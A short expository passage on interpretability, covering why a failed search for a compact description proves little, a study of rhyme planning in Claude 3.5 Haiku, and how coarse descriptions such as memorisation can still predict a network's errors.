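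A failed search does not, in general, show that a particular behaviour belongs to this group. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can find the shortest description of every string, so there may always be a pattern that nobody has noticed. The search may also fail because of limits in the tools. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems, they found that features for a possible rhyme were active before the model began the second line. They could not tell whether the model hadn't planned the rhyme in the other half or their features had failed to capture the plan.

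A brief description of a network's behaviour may be useful even when the details have no short description. Someone who knows only that a network has memorised a telephone list cannot work out anyone's number, but can predict that the network will fail on names that are not in the list. Similarly, someone who knew only that Nanda's network had memorised 30 per cent of the sums early in its training could have said which sums it was likely to get wrong, without knowing how its weights stored the answers.
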